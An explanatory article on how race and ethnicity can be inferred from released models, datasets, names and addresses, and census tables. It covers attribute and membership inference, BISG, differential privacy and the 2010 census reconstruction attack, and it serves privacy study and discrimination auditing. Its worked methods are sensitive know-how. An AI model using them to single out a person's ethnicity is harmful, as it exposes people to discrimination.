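# Inferring race and ethnicity from released machine-learning models and datasets: how it is done, whom it harms and whether it breaches privacy

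## Released models and datasets, and what can be inferred from them

Hospitals, census offices and companies publish data about people, as well as machine-learning models trained on such data. They usually remove names and addresses before release, and sometimes race and ethnicity too, but outsiders can often still infer a person's race or ethnicity. Both are sensitive attributes, meaning facts about a person that law or custom protects. Privacy researchers call anyone who tries to infer such a fact an attacker, whether that is an auditor looking for discrimination or a firm that wants to discriminate.

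One example of a released dataset is Texas's file of hospital inpatient discharges. The file for the first quarter of 2025 holds 843,945 records from 712 hospitals, according to the Texas Department of State Health Services' *Texas Hospital Inpatient Discharge Public Use Data File (PUDF) User Manual* (2025). The department leaves out names, addresses, social security numbers and admission dates. It keeps age band, sex, ZIP code, diagnosis, insurer and charges, along with one code for race and another for Hispanic origin. Buyers must promise not to identify anyone, and can be fined or jailed for doing so. A released model is a trained model that outsiders can query or download. It contains no records to read, so it is harder to tell what can be inferred from it.

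### One patient and three ways to learn her ethnicity

Dana, an invented patient, had her gallbladder removed at a hospital in San Antonio. An attacker has obtained her record of the stay, which includes her age, sex, diagnosis, procedure, insurer and bill. The ethnicity field is blank in the attacker's copy, but the hospital's copy lists her as Hispanic.

The attacker can begin by guessing Dana's ethnicity from other people's records. Suppose that records from the region show that seven in ten women of Dana's age, at that hospital and with that insurer, are Hispanic. The attacker guesses that Dana is too, and guesses of this kind will be right more often than wrong. The pattern does not depend on Dana's own record and would hold even if she had never gone to hospital. Filling in a missing attribute from population statistics alone is called imputation. Survey researchers have done it since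 the 1970s to repair incomplete questionnaires, and few people thought of it as a privacy matter. The facts used in the guess, such as the hospital and the insurer, are called proxies because they are correlated with race or ethnicity, though innocuous in themselves.

A published table can reveal Dana's ethnicity more directly. Suppose the hospital reports a running total of its Hispanic patients, and the total rises from 212 to 213 in one day. If the attacker knows that Dana was the only new patient that day, he can infer that she is recorded as Hispanic. This time the inference depends on Dana's record, because without it the total would have stayed at 212. Reconstruction, which rebuilds individual records from published statistics, applies similar arithmetic to many tables at once.

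Now suppose the hospital trains a model to predict a patient's operation from the rest of the record, including ethnicity, and puts the model online. Dana's record is in the training set, the records the model learned from. The population is the wider group those records came from, perhaps all hospital patients in Texas. The attacker fills in Dana's missing ethnicity both ways, submits both versions of her record, and compares the model's confidence in gallbladder removal, the operation she had. If confidence is much higher for the Hispanic version, the attacker concludes that Dana is Hispanic. In attribute inference, as here, an attacker uses a release and partial knowledge of a person's record to infer a missing attribute.

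An attacker with black-box access can only send queries to a model and read its answers. An attacker with white-box access can also see the model's weights and its internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce an answer. *SoK* (Oualha, 2025), a survey of privacy technologies, makes the same distinction and lists ethnicity among the attributes that attackers target.

Unlike the running total, the model's answer about Dana has two possible explanations. The model may have fitted her record so closely that it responds differently when someone guesses her ethnicity correctly. Or it may have learned that patients of her age, with her insurer and her diagnosis, more often have this operation if they are Hispanic, in which case it would have given much the same answer if Dana had been left out of the training set. The attacker ends up with the same belief either way, but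 withholding her record would have protected Dana only in the first case. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, distinguish the "generally unavoidable risks" of imputation from the potentially avoidable risk that a person runs by contributing data. Telling the two apart in real models takes careful experiments, and the results depend heavily on what the attacker already knows.

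Membership inference means working out whether a given person's record was in a model's training set, which is sometimes enough to reveal a trait of that person. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, gives the example of a model trained on loan defaults, where a person's presence in the training set suggests that they defaulted. Similarly, if a health programme for American Indian patients trained a model only on its own records, anyone who found out that Dana's record was in the training set would come close to knowing her ethnicity. The guide also describes property inference, which targets a statistic of the whole training set, such as the share of one demographic group. This does not single anyone out, although an attacker could use the share in an imputation. Oualha treats attribute and property inference as subtypes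 of membership inference, while Kiribuchi and colleagues list all three separately.

### Why deleting the race column does not remove race

Deleting the race column from a dataset is the obvious precaution, and it gives some protection because anyone who wants to know a person's race must then guess it from the other columns. The accuracy of the guess depends on what those columns contain.

Jayaraman and Evans measured this on a dataset they built from the 2006 edition of the Texas hospital file, with 925,128 records from 441 hospitals. They trained a neural network on 5,000 complete records, then had it rank 10,000 other patients by how likely each was to be Hispanic. About 28% of the patients were. The researchers had left out race, which tracks ethnicity closely, so the network had to rely on fields like age, length of stay, diagnosis and charges. Of the 100 patients it ranked highest,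 about 62 were recorded as Hispanic. In a second dataset, drawn from the 2019 US census microdata, the target was people listed as Asian, who made up about 6% of the records. About 91 of the top 100 were correct. That dataset's dozen columns include native country, which presumably accounted for much of the accuracy.

Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who really have the attribute, so these results are PPVs of 0.62 and 0.91. Accuracy alone would not have shown how reliable these guesses were. In the Texas data, a rule that labels everyone non-Hispanic is 72% accurate but identifies no Hispanic patients. The imputation was also 72% accurate, yet its most confident guesses were right more than twice as often as random picks would have been. PPV doesn't account for the people the attacker missed. In this case, the attacker correctly identified 62 of roughly 2,800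 Hispanic patients.

None of these results used a released model, so they can serve as a baseline for the accuracy an attacker would reach without one. Only accuracy above that baseline can be attributed to a release. For example, if a later attack on a model trained on the Texas records reaches a PPV of 0.64, about 0.02 of that can be attributed to the model and the rest to the other columns.

The baseline, however, depends on how much data the attacker already has. When Jayaraman and Evans cut the attacker's complete records from 5,000 to 500, the PPV of imputation on the Texas data fell to 0.39. With 50 records it was 0.24, a little worse than picking patients at random. The same model could therefore reveal nothing new to a hospital chain with its own patient files but a good deal to an outsider who has hardly any. A claim that a release "leaks" ethnicity means little unless it specifies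 what the attacker knew beforehand.

Partial deletion can also leave clues about race. If a hospital has fewer than ten patients of a given race, the Texas health department changes their race code to "Other" and blanks their ethnicity. This hides the exact label, but at a hospital where nearly all the patients are White, a blank ethnicity field is a hint that the patient is not White, unless the field is blank for some other reason.

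### Differential privacy

Suppression rules like the Texas one guard against particular attacks. In 2006, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a more general standard called differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that a release would look nearly the same with or without any one person's record.

Let D be a dataset and let D′ be the same dataset with one record added or removed. Let M be the procedure that turns a dataset into a release, with some randomness in it, and let S be any set of possible results. M satisfies differential privacy at level ε (epsilon) if, for every such pair of datasets and every S,

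Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) in S].

In words, no result may be more than e^ε times as likely with a person's record as without it. D and D′ can trade places, so the same limit applies in the other direction. *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds* (Pathiraja and Reiter, 2026) explains a second version of the definition, which compares datasets of equal size that differ in one record. For Dana, that version compares a dataset that lists her as Hispanic with one that lists her as something else.

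The simplest way to meet the standard is to add random noise. One patient can change the hospital's count of Hispanic patients by at most 1, so the usual method is to add noise from a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak, with scale 1/ε. At ε = 0.1 the noise averages about 10 in size, which hides a change from 212 to 213. At ε = 10 it averages 0.1, so an attacker could recover the true count more than 99% of the time by rounding the published figure to the nearest whole number.

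The value of ε limits how much a release can change an attacker's beliefs. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (Kazan, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a manager who thinks it 50% likely that a certain employee gave a critical answer in a staff survey. If the employer publishes the tallies at ε = 0.1, the manager's estimate must stay between 48% and 52%. More generally, if an attacker knows every other record in full and assigns probability p to the target's being in the dataset, that probability must lie between p / (p + (1 − p)e^ε) and p / (p + (1 − p)e^−ε) after the release. The table shows these limits for a few values.

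| ε | e^ε | A belief of 50% can move to | A belief of 10% can move to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 48% to 52% | 9% to 11% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 27% to 73% | 4% to 23% |
| 5 | 148 | 1% to 99% | under 0.1% to 94% |

The formula rules out very little once ε reaches 5. Smaller values reduce accuracy because they require more noise. The ε values of separate releases from the same data add up, so twelve tables at ε = 0.1 each have a combined ε of 1.2. Many systems use a looser definition that adds a small number δ to the right-hand side of the inequality. Kazan and colleagues show that with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.0000001, the manager's estimate still falls within the same narrow range with at least 99% probability.

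There is no agreed limit on ε. Pathiraja and Reiter note that researchers recommend values below 1 but practitioners use larger ones. They suggest that data custodians first decide how much a person's participation may raise an attacker's odds, perhaps by no more than a factor of two, and then derive ε from that limit. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) warns that organisations can use the label "differential privacy" to imply a guarantee that a large ε does not provide, and questions whether any value except zero has a clear privacy interpretation. It also acknowledges that the US Census Bureau found that larger values gave some protection against an actual attack. The US standards agency NIST, which finalised guidelines for evaluating such guarantees in 2025, sees a lack of standards as an obstacle, even though large technology companies and the Census Bureau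 already use the method. These debates all concern what a single record adds to a release, but people also dispute whether privacy should cover only that.

### Self-reported and observed race

An attacker who infers Dana's ethnicity is predicting an entry on a form, which no laboratory test could confirm. *Use of race, ethnicity, and ancestry data in health research* (Lu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) describes race as a socio-political construct that sorts people by perceived physical differences. It describes ethnicity as shared culture, including language, religion and nationality, and sometimes common ancestry. It finds no agreed boundary between the two terms.

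Either the person or an observer supplies the race or ethnicity entry, and the two can disagree. In one US health survey that Lu and colleagues review, observers agreed with the self-reports of 98% of White and 96% of Black participants, but only 35% of Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander participants. *Transition to the new race/ethnicity data collection standards*, a study of US veterans' health records, found that observers had recorded as White 58% of the veterans who called themselves American Indian or Alaska Native and 47% of those who called themselves Asian or Pacific Islander.

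Hospital records also misstate race and ethnicity. *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* reports Klinger and colleagues' finding that electronic records correctly identified 70.9% of patients who said they were Black and 83.8% of those who said they were Hispanic. The records seldom listed someone as Black or Hispanic who did not identify that way. *Assessing the accuracy of electronic health record gender identity and REaL data*, a much smaller survey of 117 patients, found that the record contradicted the patient's stated race in 13% of cases and ethnicity in 6%. *Race and Ethnicity Misclassification in Hospital Discharge Data*, a study of Florida, found that error rates vary between hospitals, so a statewide figure is a poor guide to any one hospital.

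The Texas file mixes race and ethnicity reported by patients with entries judged by hospital staff. The Texas Department of State Health Services' *Health Facilities Numbered Letter, Volume 24 Number 4* (2021) tells staff to ask patients for their race and ethnicity, and to use their "best judgment" when a patient declines to answer. It also mentions a facility whose software had coded every patient as Asian or Pacific Islander. For the 2006 data, which Jayaraman and Evans used, the department's *User Manual Texas Hospital Inpatient Discharge Public Use Data File (PUDF)* (2006) warns that hospitals generally do not collect race and ethnicity and that the entries "may be subjectively captured".

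If a clerk had entered Dana as non-Hispanic, an attacker who flagged her as Hispanic would be marked wrong, lowering the PPV, even though Dana identifies as Hispanic. Some of the 38 apparent errors among the top 100 Texas patients may be of this kind, but nobody can tell how many. Texas also uses five race codes, with Asian and Pacific Islander patients in one group and Hispanic origin in a separate field, while the census extract has seven values for race. The scores of 0.62 and 0.91 are therefore based on different categories as well as different populations.

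Self-reported race is not fixed either. Lu and colleagues cite an analysis in which 6.1% of US census respondents, about 9.8 million people, reported a different race in 2010 than in 2000. In a survey of American adolescents in the 1990s, 12% gave one race at home and another at school. Lu and colleagues still prefer self-report for most research, except in studies of discrimination, where the race others perceive a person to be may better explain how they treat that person than the race the person would report.

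## Guessing race from names and addresses

The Texas hospital file leaves out names and addresses, but voter rolls, loan files and customer lists usually include both. In the United States, the standard way to guess race from them is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which Marc Elliott and colleagues published in 2009 and tested on health plan members. BISG imputes race by combining two public census tables, one on surnames and one on places, and it works just as well for people the census missed. Anyone who has a person's name and address can make a BISG guess without any further release, so the baseline for such an attacker should include BISG's accuracy. Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues nonetheless count accurate BISG guesses as a disclosure risk in *The Essential Role of Policy Evaluation for the 2020 Census* (2022), which other experts dispute.

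### How BISG works

The surname table shows how people with a given surname described their race in the census. The latest version, the Census Bureau's *Frequently Occurring First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026), covers 156,621 surnames, each shared by at least 100 people. According to the bureau's announcement, *Most Common First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026), 91% of people named Garcia identified as Hispanic. One person's answer can change a surname's percentages by about one point at most, and usually by far less.

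This table supplies P(race | surname), the probability that someone with a given surname belongs to each group. Census population counts supply P(location | race), the share of each group that lives in a given place. Bayes' rule combines them:

P(race | surname, location) ∝ P(race | surname) · P(location | race).

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Each group's final probability is the product of its two figures divided by the sum of the products for all groups.

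The formula is valid only if surname and location are independent among people of the same race. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces US consumer lending law, explains this in *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014). The assumption would fail, for instance, if Black people named Jones were more likely than other Black people to live in a certain neighbourhood. Dasanaike and Imai (2026) give a more realistic example in *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction*. Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese Americans tend to have different surnames and live in different places, but BISG puts them all in one Asian group.

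The CFPB gives the example of a person named Smith who lives in California. The example uses surname data from 2000 and adult population counts from 2010. In this table, and throughout BISG, Hispanic people of any race form one group and the other groups exclude them.

| Group | Share of Smiths | Share of the group living in California | Product | BISG probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 73.35% | 7.91% | 5.80% | 72.00% |
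| Black | 22.22% | 6.03% | 1.34% | 16.61% |
| Hispanic | 1.56% | 27.76% | 0.43% | 5.37% |
| Multiracial | 1.63% | 17.52% | 0.29% | 3.54% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 0.40% | 33.35% | 0.13% | 1.65% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.85% | 7.86% | 0.07% | 0.83% |

The products add up to about 8.06%, so the chance that this Smith is Black is 1.34 divided by 8.06, or 16.6%. The chance that he or she is Hispanic more than triples, because 28% of Hispanic adults live in California, compared with 12% of all adults.

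The CFPB used a whole state only to keep the example simple. In practice, when it has an exact address, it uses the census block group, an area of a few streets. An area this small can change the estimate much more than a state does. If a block group's share of the country's Black adults were ten times its share of the country's White adults, a Smith living there would be about three times as likely to be Black as White.

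### First names and neural classifiers

About one American in ten has a surname too rare for the census list. For these people, BISG can use only their location. Dasanaike and Imai checked the list against voter files from North Carolina and Florida, where voters state their race when they register. The list lacked the surnames of 16–18% of Asian voters and 10–12% of Hispanic voters, compared with 6–11% of White voters. For Asian and Hispanic voters with unlisted surnames, BISG did barely better than chance.

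First names help fill the gap. In 2018 Ioan Voicu extended BISG by multiplying in a third factor, P(first name | race), which requires first names to be independent of surname and location as well. The Census Bureau did not publish data on first names by race until April 2026, so researchers turned to voter files. Rosenman, Olivella and Imai (2023) built public dictionaries of names by race from the files of six Southern states that record voters' race. Dasanaike and Imai count 136,000 first names, 125,000 middle names and 338,000 surnames in them. Most states, including California, do not ask voters for their race, so *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026), a study of Los Angeles, uses an improved version of BISG with an expanded name dictionary.

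Neural classifiers can handle names that aren't in any dictionary, because they learn from the spelling. Sood and Laohaprapanon (2018), in *Predicting Race and Ethnicity From the Sequence of Characters in a Name*, trained one on Florida's voter file. They dropped multiracial and Native American voters because there were so few. *Can We Trust Race Prediction?* (2023) uses voter data from nearly the whole country but also keeps only Asian, Black, Hispanic and White people. A classifier trained this way can't predict the groups left out of its data, so it misclassifies everyone in them.

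Dasanaike and Imai used a language model to turn each full name into 1,024 numbers, then trained a second network to predict race from those numbers. They trained it on the names and stated race of two million voters from Alabama, Georgia, Louisiana and South Carolina, and tested it on two million from North Carolina and Florida. Among voters with unlisted surnames, it was more precise than BISG and the first-name extension for every group they plotted. In North Carolina, BISG's estimates of the Hispanic share of such voters in a census tract were off by 12.2 percentage points on average, and the new model's by 3.0. The researchers have released the trained weights for anyone to download, but the model's accuracy in the two test states must come almost entirely from general naming patterns, since its training set held no records from either state.

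Other researchers use large language models where census name tables do not exist. *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) replaces the surname table with lists of names typical of each group, which a language model can write. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026) proposes prompting the model directly for a person's ethnicity. This needs no labelled records, because the books and news articles that models learn from often mention people's names alongside their ethnicity. For a well-known person, though, the model may reproduce what someone wrote about them, so the answer may not come from a population pattern alone.

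### Accuracy by group

BISG picks the wrong group for 15.1% of Florida voters, according to *STRATA* (2025), a paper on race inference in lending and housing. This is an average, and error rates can differ greatly between groups. The CFPB tested BISG on 190,435 mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 that stated the applicant's race. It left out about 26,000 others, nearly all because the surname wasn't on the census list. The next table, calculated from the CFPB's counts, shows what happens if an attacker flags everyone whose BISG probability for a group is at least 80%.

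| Group | Share of applicants | People flagged | PPV | Share of the group found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 82.9% | 143,432 | 0.97 | 88% |
| Black | 6.2% | 5,210 | 0.89 | 39% |
| Hispanic | 5.8% | 8,314 | 0.87 | 65% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 4.5% | 7,411 | 0.85 | 73% |
| Multiracial | 0.4% | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.1% | 6 | 0.17 | under 1% |

For Hispanic ethnicity, imputation without names reached a PPV of 0.62 on the top 100 Texas patients. BISG reached 0.87 on more than 8,000 people, in a sample where Hispanic people were much rarer. The populations differ, but an attacker who knows names and addresses clearly starts with far more accurate guesses.

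The method identifies a smaller share of Black applicants than of Hispanic or Asian applicants because Black and White Americans share many surnames. In the CFPB's sample, the correlation between the estimated probability of being Black and the applicant's reported race was 0.40 with surnames alone, 0.58 with location alone and 0.70 with both. For Hispanic applicants, the correlation was 0.78 with surnames alone, and adding location raised it only to 0.81.

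Relying on location causes errors in mixed neighbourhoods and for people who live mainly among another group. A Black applicant named Smith in a mostly White suburb will usually be classified as White. Dasanaike and Imai found that, among voters with unlisted surnames, BISG made its largest errors on Black and Hispanic voters in the richest areas and on White voters in the poorest. The pattern weakened considerably when they added better information from names.

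BISG rarely identifies multiracial and American Indian applicants, presumably because few surnames or neighbourhoods belong mainly to either group. *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (Greengard and Gelman, 2023) found consistently poor relative accuracy for small groups.

Changing surnames at marriage causes further errors, mostly for women. Dasanaike (2026), in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, tested the first-name extension of BISG on voter files from the six Southern states. The method correctly classified 55% of Asian women but 65% of Asian men, and 79% of Hispanic women but 86% of Hispanic men. The difference was small for White voters, and the method was slightly more accurate for Black women than for Black men.

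To test whether married surnames were responsible, Dasanaike used North Carolina records that preserve voters' earlier surnames. Among women who now shared a surname with a man of another race at the same address, the method correctly classified 11% of Hispanic women and 14% of Asian women using their current surnames, compared with 51% and 40% using their earlier ones. Earlier surnames gave no improvement for women whose partner was of the same race, which is strong evidence that the husband's surname causes the error. But surname changes don't explain the whole gap between men and women. Excluding all women with the surname of a partner of another race reduced the gap among Asian voters from 9.6 to 4.9 percentage points.

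### Testing for discrimination

US law generally forbids lenders to ask applicants their race, except for home mortgages. Car lenders, credit card companies and their regulators therefore can't directly check whether these companies treat racial groups differently. The CFPB adopted BISG to estimate applicants' race instead.

In 2013 the CFPB and the Justice Department accused the car lender Ally of allowing dealers to charge Black, Hispanic and Asian borrowers higher interest, and Ally settled. The CFPB had applied BISG to all of Ally's borrowers with listed surnames. *The Problems In CFPB Process For Identifying Race* (Edgeworth Economics, 2016) illustrates the calculation with a Ms Smith whose neighbourhood is 67% White and 12% Black. BISG gives her a 74.7% chance of being White and a 20.4% chance of being Black. These probabilities can show a difference in average prices across many thousands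 of loans, but they cannot establish that Ms Smith is Black or that Ally overcharged her.

Critics had reason to worry that BISG overcounts. In the CFPB's mortgage test, its probabilities added up to 14,262 Black applicants, 20% more than the 11,871 who reported being Black. The bureau suggested that this might be because mortgage applicants are more likely to be White than the general population counted in the census tables.

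Errors can also hide discrimination. Suppose every Hispanic applicant in the mortgage sample paid $100 more than everyone else. An auditor who flagged people at the 80% cut-off and compared average prices would find a gap of only about $85, because some of those flagged are not Hispanic and many Hispanic applicants remain in the comparison group. For this kind of reason, the CFPB uses the probabilities directly instead of a cut-off.

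*Estimating racial disparities when race is not observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) introduced a correction called BIRDiE. On North Carolina voters, it reduced the error in estimated racial differences in party registration by up to 84%. The paper also applied it to tax records to estimate which racial groups benefit from the mortgage interest deduction. BIRDiE assumes that the outcome is unrelated to surname once race, location and other known characteristics are accounted for, and married surnames break that assumption. Asian women with White partners register as Democrats less often than other Asian women, and BISG tends to count them as White. Dasanaike found that, as a result, BIRDiE estimated the partisan gap between Asian women and men at 9.4 percentage points, compared with 5.2 using self-reported race.

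The CFPB most needed BISG for disparate-impact cases, in which a neutral practice disproportionately harms one group. It told Congress in spring 2026 that it no longer pursued these cases and was looking instead for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) also describes a new rule, effective 21 July 2026, that removes disparate impact from the bureau's credit regulation. Lenders still have reasons to test for disparate impact themselves, because federal housing law and some state laws continue to recognise it, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) points out.

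Online platforms have also inferred race to look for discrimination. Under a 2022 settlement with the Justice Department, Meta built a system to reduce racial disparities in who sees housing advertisements. The department said that court oversight of the system would run until 27 June 2026. Guidehouse, the outside reviewer, checked Meta's use of BISG with a 50% cut-off. In the CFPB's mortgage sample, lowering the cut-off from 80% to 50% would raise the share of Black applicants found from 39% to 60%, but reduce the share of applicants classified as Black who were Black from 89% to 73%.

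Airbnb's Project Lighthouse, which began in 2020, measures whether hosts accept guests of different races equally often. It estimates perceived race, the race a host would likely assume. According to Fortune's *Airbnb discrimination study finds evidence of racial bias* (2022), Airbnb's first large analysis judged race from first names and profile photos in a random sample of 750,000 reservation requests from 2021. According to Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024), guests of every perceived race had more than 90% of their requests confirmed, but the rates differed, most between guests perceived as Black and those perceived as White.

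Airbnb's *2024 update*, a page on its website, says the tool is in use in the United States. The company says it analyses trends only in aggregate and does not link perceived race to particular people or accounts. If this works as described, an employee could not look up the race Airbnb had assigned to a guest. A host can still guess a guest's race from the same name and photo, though Airbnb has changed when hosts see guests' photos. In a 2025 version of the update, Airbnb reported that the gaps between groups had narrowed.

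## Recovering race and ethnicity from published census tables

The census tables behind BISG describe groups, but when tables are detailed enough, an outsider can use them to work out one person's answers. Answering the US census is compulsory. In return, Title 13 of the US Code forbids the Census Bureau to publish anything that would reveal an individual's answers, and employees who disclose them face fines and prison. This promise matters to response rates. In a survey before the 2020 census, 28% of people were very or extremely concerned about the confidentiality of their answers. Abowd (2021), then the bureau's chief scientist, reports that figure in *Declaration of John M. Abowd*, a sworn statement for a lawsuit over the census.

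The US Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census. Most describe single census blocks, the smallest areas the bureau uses, and some blocks have only one resident.

### Rebuilding records from tables

Reconstruction treats each published figure as an equation about the unknown records behind it. Ted, in *Demystifying the US Census Bureau's reconstruction attack*, a blog post by a privacy researcher, imagines a block with four residents and these published figures:

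- Two of the four residents are 17 years old.
- Two residents are White and two are Asian.
- The average age is 30 for the White residents and 32 for the Asian residents.

If both 17-year-olds were White, the White average would be 17, not 30. They can't both be Asian either, for the same reason, so there must be one of each. Let w be the age of the other White resident and a the age of the other Asian resident. Then

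(17 + w) / 2 = 30, so w = 43, and (17 + a) / 2 = 32, so a = 47.

Only one set of four records fits the figures. Although no single figure describes an individual, an attacker with a marketing list that shows a 47-year-old on the block now knows that this person is Asian. Without the two averages, the attacker could not have told whether the 17-year-olds were of the same race. Each additional table rules out more of the possible sets of records.

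The bureau doesn't publish average ages by block, but its counts by sex, age, race and ethnicity can be used in the same way. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) takes its simplest example from a block in Yankton, South Dakota, that had one resident in 2010. One table showed that the resident was White, another that he was a man aged 25 to 29, and a third that he was not Hispanic.

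Another example is a block of 16 people in Jefferson County, Alabama. The tables show 12 Black and 4 White residents, none of them Hispanic. Only one set of 16 records fits all the counts, and in it the one man aged 67 to 69 is White. An attacker who guessed from the block's majority would have concluded that he was Black. The attacker can infer his race correctly from the tables only because they include his record.

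### The attack on the 2010 census

Between 2016 and 2019 the bureau's researchers tried to reconstruct individual records from its own 2010 tables. They used about 6 billion of the 150 billion statistics, all of them counts of people by sex, age, race and ethnicity. The tables for census blocks grouped most adults into age bands, often five years wide, while those for census tracts, which are larger, gave single years of age. Respondents could tick any combination of six race categories, which makes 63 possible answers, or 126 when combined with Hispanic origin. The researchers used commercial optimisation software to search for a set of records that would produce exactly the published counts.

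The attack produced 308.7 million reconstructed records, one for every resident. According to Abowd, 46% matched the confidential census answers on block, sex, exact age, race and ethnicity. Most of the errors were in age. Abowd and colleagues later refined the attack and compared ages in 38 bands instead of single years, which raised the match rate to 92%.

The 2010 tables already had some protection. Before compiling them, the Census Bureau swapped the records of some households with those of nearby households that had the same number of adults and children. It most often chose households that stood out on small blocks, and it kept the details of the swapping secret. An attacker can therefore reconstruct only the records as they stood after swapping, but these still matched the original answers for about 96% of people.

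The rebuilt records had no names, so the researchers matched them by block, sex and age to consumer lists from five companies, which included people's names, addresses, sex and dates of birth. They linked 138 million rebuilt records to a name and, using the confidential census file, confirmed 52 million of the links, or 17% of the population. For those people, the race and ethnicity in the rebuilt record matched the named person's census form. An attacker who knew their names, addresses, sex and ages would have learned their race and ethnicity.

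That gives a PPV of 38% (census researchers call it precision). The main weakness was that the consumer lists were often out of date. An employer or a government agency may hold much better records, so the researchers repeated the exercise with the names, addresses, sexes and ages from the census itself. This raised the number of correct identifications to 179 million and the PPV to 75%. On blocks with fewer than ten people, the PPV was 72% with the consumer lists and 97% with the census-quality data. The refined attack identified more people, 68 million with the consumer lists and 209 million with the census-quality data.

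### Comparison with guessing

Many of these answers would have been easy to guess. Ruggles and Van Riper (2021) objected in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* that the bureau had never compared its results with chance. They simulated 10,000 blocks using the national distribution of age and sex, then picked ages and sexes at random. In 52.6% of cases, someone on the block matched the random pick. They also calculated that assigning everyone their block's most common race and ethnicity would be right for 77.8% of people, because most blocks are fairly homogeneous. Multiplying the two figures gives 40.9%, not far below the bureau's 46.5%.

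They also found it suspicious that the bureau's match rate was about three times as high on large blocks as on small ones. Real reconstruction should work best on blocks with few people, whereas a random guess is more likely to match someone on a block with many.

The 40.9% is a high estimate of how often guesses would match by chance. A random pick counts as a match if anyone on the block fits, so many picks can match the same resident, while the bureau paired each resident with at most one rebuilt record. The figure also depends partly on guessing age and sex, which an attacker with a consumer list already knows. The 77.8% is more relevant to someone who wants to learn race.

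In *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (2022), the computer scientist Paul Francis guessed adults' race and ethnicity from their street address alone, by assuming that everyone belonged to the most common group on their block. The guesses covered 98% of people and had an average positive predictive value (PPV, the share of guesses that are correct) of 75%. The Census Bureau's attack with census-quality data reached the same PPV for 85% of people, and it also needed their age and sex. Francis's guesses had a PPV of at least 95% for 23% of people, and practically 100% for 11%, because everyone on the block belonged to the same group.

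Francis ran this test on a version of the 2010 tables to which the bureau had added noise for differential privacy, and the noise made almost no difference. Kenny and colleagues had found much the same when they combined block data with names. The bureau publishes the tables so that people can learn the make-up of a neighbourhood. Francis argues that a privacy measure that counts such guesses as failures is a bad measure, and does not conclude that the tables are unsafe.

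*A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* (Muralidhar, 2022) raises a further objection. The bureau's software stopped at the first set of records that fitted the tables. A practically infinite number of other sets may also fit, each with different answers for the same people, so an attacker who found one set would have no reason to trust it.

### People who differ from their neighbours

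The critics were right about the national totals. Abowd and colleagues found that guessing each block's most common race and ethnicity correctly identified 76 million people on the consumer lists, compared with 68 million for their own attack. The 52 million in the original announcement is therefore a poor measure of how much the tables revealed.

Abowd and colleagues argue that the totals are the wrong test, because a breach of confidentiality is an inference that the attacker could not have made if the bureau had left that person's record out. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7% of residents identified as White in 2020, so anyone can guess with 96.7% confidence that a resident is White. They do not count this guess as a breach, because anyone could make it whether or not the resident answered the census.

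Testing this directly would mean redoing the tables and the attack once for each resident. The researchers instead looked at people whose race and ethnicity differed from the most common combination on their block, because their neighbours' race and ethnicity would be little help in guessing theirs. They then kept only those who were the sole person of their sex and age band on the block and whose block had a single possible solution, which left about 3.4 million people.

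The table shows how often each method gave the right race and ethnicity. The last row is for random guesses, weighted by each group's share of the block's population.

| Method | Everyone, consumer lists | Everyone, census-quality data | The 3.4 million group, consumer lists | The 3.4 million group, census-quality data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt records | 41% | 78% | 95% | 95% |
| Most common race and ethnicity on the block | 46% | 77% | 3% | 3% |
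| Random pick in proportion | 40% | 66% | 21% | 20% |

For these people, reconstruction is far better than guessing from the neighbours, and the advantage comes from their own census records. This is a good answer to Ruggles and Van Riper and to Francis, who use averages that don't show the difference.

The researchers also partly answer Muralidhar with a program that calculates how much any two solutions for a block can differ. When ages are grouped into bands, 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, have only one solution. An attacker can run the same calculation on the public tables to learn which blocks these are. The other blocks tend to be larger. Nationwide, up to 20% of reconstructed records could differ from the confidential ones. The uncertainty is in race and ethnicity, because the tables determine everyone's sex and age band.

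In *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics*, Dick, Dwork and colleagues present an attack that ranks reconstructed records by how likely each is to appear in the real data, so an attacker could concentrate on the most reliable ones. Keller and Abowd (2023), in their commentary *Database Reconstruction Does Compromise Confidentiality*, call this work a compelling answer to the question of how much risk a large set of statistics creates.

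The 95% figure needs qualification. The researchers used the true census answers to pick out people who differ from their neighbours, so guessing the majority race was bound to fail. The random pick, at about 20%, is a fairer comparison. The consumer-list results cover only people listed on the right block. Only 37% of list entries matched the census on person, block, sex and age band, and an attacker could not easily tell which ones. Of the 3.4 million people, the attack produced an answer for 2.4 million when it used census-quality data, and was right about 2.3 million. With consumer lists, it was right about 560,000.

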